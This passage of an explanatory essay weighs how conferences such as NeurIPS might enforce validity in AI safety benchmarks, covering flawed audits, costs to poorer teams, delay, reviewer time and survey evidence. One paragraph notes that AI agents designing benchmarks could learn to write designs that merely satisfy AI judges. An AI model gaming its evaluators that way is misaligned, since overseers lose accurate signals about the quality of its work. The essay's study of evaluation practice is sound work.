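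Some of those answers would contain working phishing emails, so the authors might not want to publish them openly. NeurIPS already allows restricted access to datasets for ethical reasons. Authors could release the verdicts to everyone and the full answers only to approved researchers.

Audits can also go wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined two models on each of five benchmarks, including BBQ, XSTest and TruthfulQA. None of the ten pairings justified a conclusion about whether the benchmark was valid. Three were ineligible for the analysis, three relied on a scoring method that nobody had validated, and two failed other checks. The remaining two, both with TruthfulQA, passed every check in use, but the auditors treated them as exploratory because two further checks had only been proposed. If a conference required audits without saying what counts as a good one, it might get an unreliable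 audit result in addition to an unreliable benchmark score.

### Who pays, and what gets delayed?

Rich groups would probably find strict rules easier to follow. Reuel's team warns that requiring researchers to involve subject experts could disadvantage those with fewer resources and connections, and Yu's team has a similar worry about its own recommendations. A company can use its own logs to estimate how often people ask for phishing emails, while a university team in a poorer country may have to rely on an old public collection of chats, mostly in English.

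Bean's approach allows authors with less money to make a narrower claim. A team that can't measure real use can report how five models answered 200 prompts, explain why it skipped the item on realism, and make no claim about overall safety. But reviewers may find this modest paper less exciting than one with bigger claims and the same evidence. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward openness about limitations, which helps only if they do so.

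Delay is a more serious concern for new risks. If a new kind of attack works on agents that companies already sell, waiting months for a representative sample of cases could leave users exposed. But researchers can publish a few confirmed failures immediately, label the test as provisional, and do the statistical work before anyone uses it to compare models. Even the full 170 hours in the invented example is short compared with the 20 weeks between the 2026 NeurIPS deadline and its decisions.

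### Reviewers' time

Reviewers are the weakest part of any plan to enforce validity through conferences. Some respondents to the 2025 survey had not opened the dataset they were judging. In 2026, reviewers did not have to read supplementary material. A paper's main text is limited to nine pages, so a long validity checklist is likely to end up in the supplement, and authors who follow Bean's advice may put their best evidence there.

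Expertise is in short supply as well as time. The organisers say that each paper needs one reviewer who understands data and another who knows the subject, and that their pool of reviewers lacks range. An expert on language models may not know whether a phishing prompt resembles anything a real fraudster would ask.

Software could do some of the reviewing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents design benchmarks and five separate AI judges review each design. One judge assesses only construct validity, including whether the benchmark measures the intended ability or just a quirk of the scoring. The agents see the exact criteria in advance, which gives them a clear target but could also teach them to write designs that merely satisfy the judges. The judges' ratings would need to be checked against those of human experts, as with AI judges that score jailbreaks.

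In 2026, NeurIPS banned reviewers in this track from using language models, partly to protect the confidentiality of submissions. Authors could still run such checks before submitting. *BenchBrowser* (2026) gives benchmark users a low-cost way to find the items relevant to their needs and see whether those items test the right thing. Someone choosing a model for a bank could look for prompts about fraud instead of trusting a general safety score.

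### What has anyone measured?

The NeurIPS surveys are the most direct evidence of how people responded to a standard. Of the 851 authors who answered in 2025, 58 per cent agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 63 per cent thought the hosting and metadata rules had raised standards. Of the 155 reviewers who answered, 69 per cent found the automated metadata reports useful.

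These are opinions about the process, and the organisers collected them after authors had learned whether their papers were accepted, which may have influenced the answers. The surveys did not test whether the benchmarks had become more valid. The fact that a paper like *CRAwLeR* cites Bean's recommendations also does not show that the paper would have been worse without them.

A better study would take fairly little work. Researchers could take 100 benchmark papers from the 2025 track and 100 from 2026, hide the year, and score them with the questions that Bean's reviewers used. If 16 per cent of the 2025 papers used statistical tests or error estimates, as in Bean's sample, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 33 per cent, but it would probably miss a rise to 20 per cent. To find out whether the better-documented benchmarks were more valid, the researchers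 would also have to test a sample of the benchmarks themselves, for instance by having people relabel the answers.
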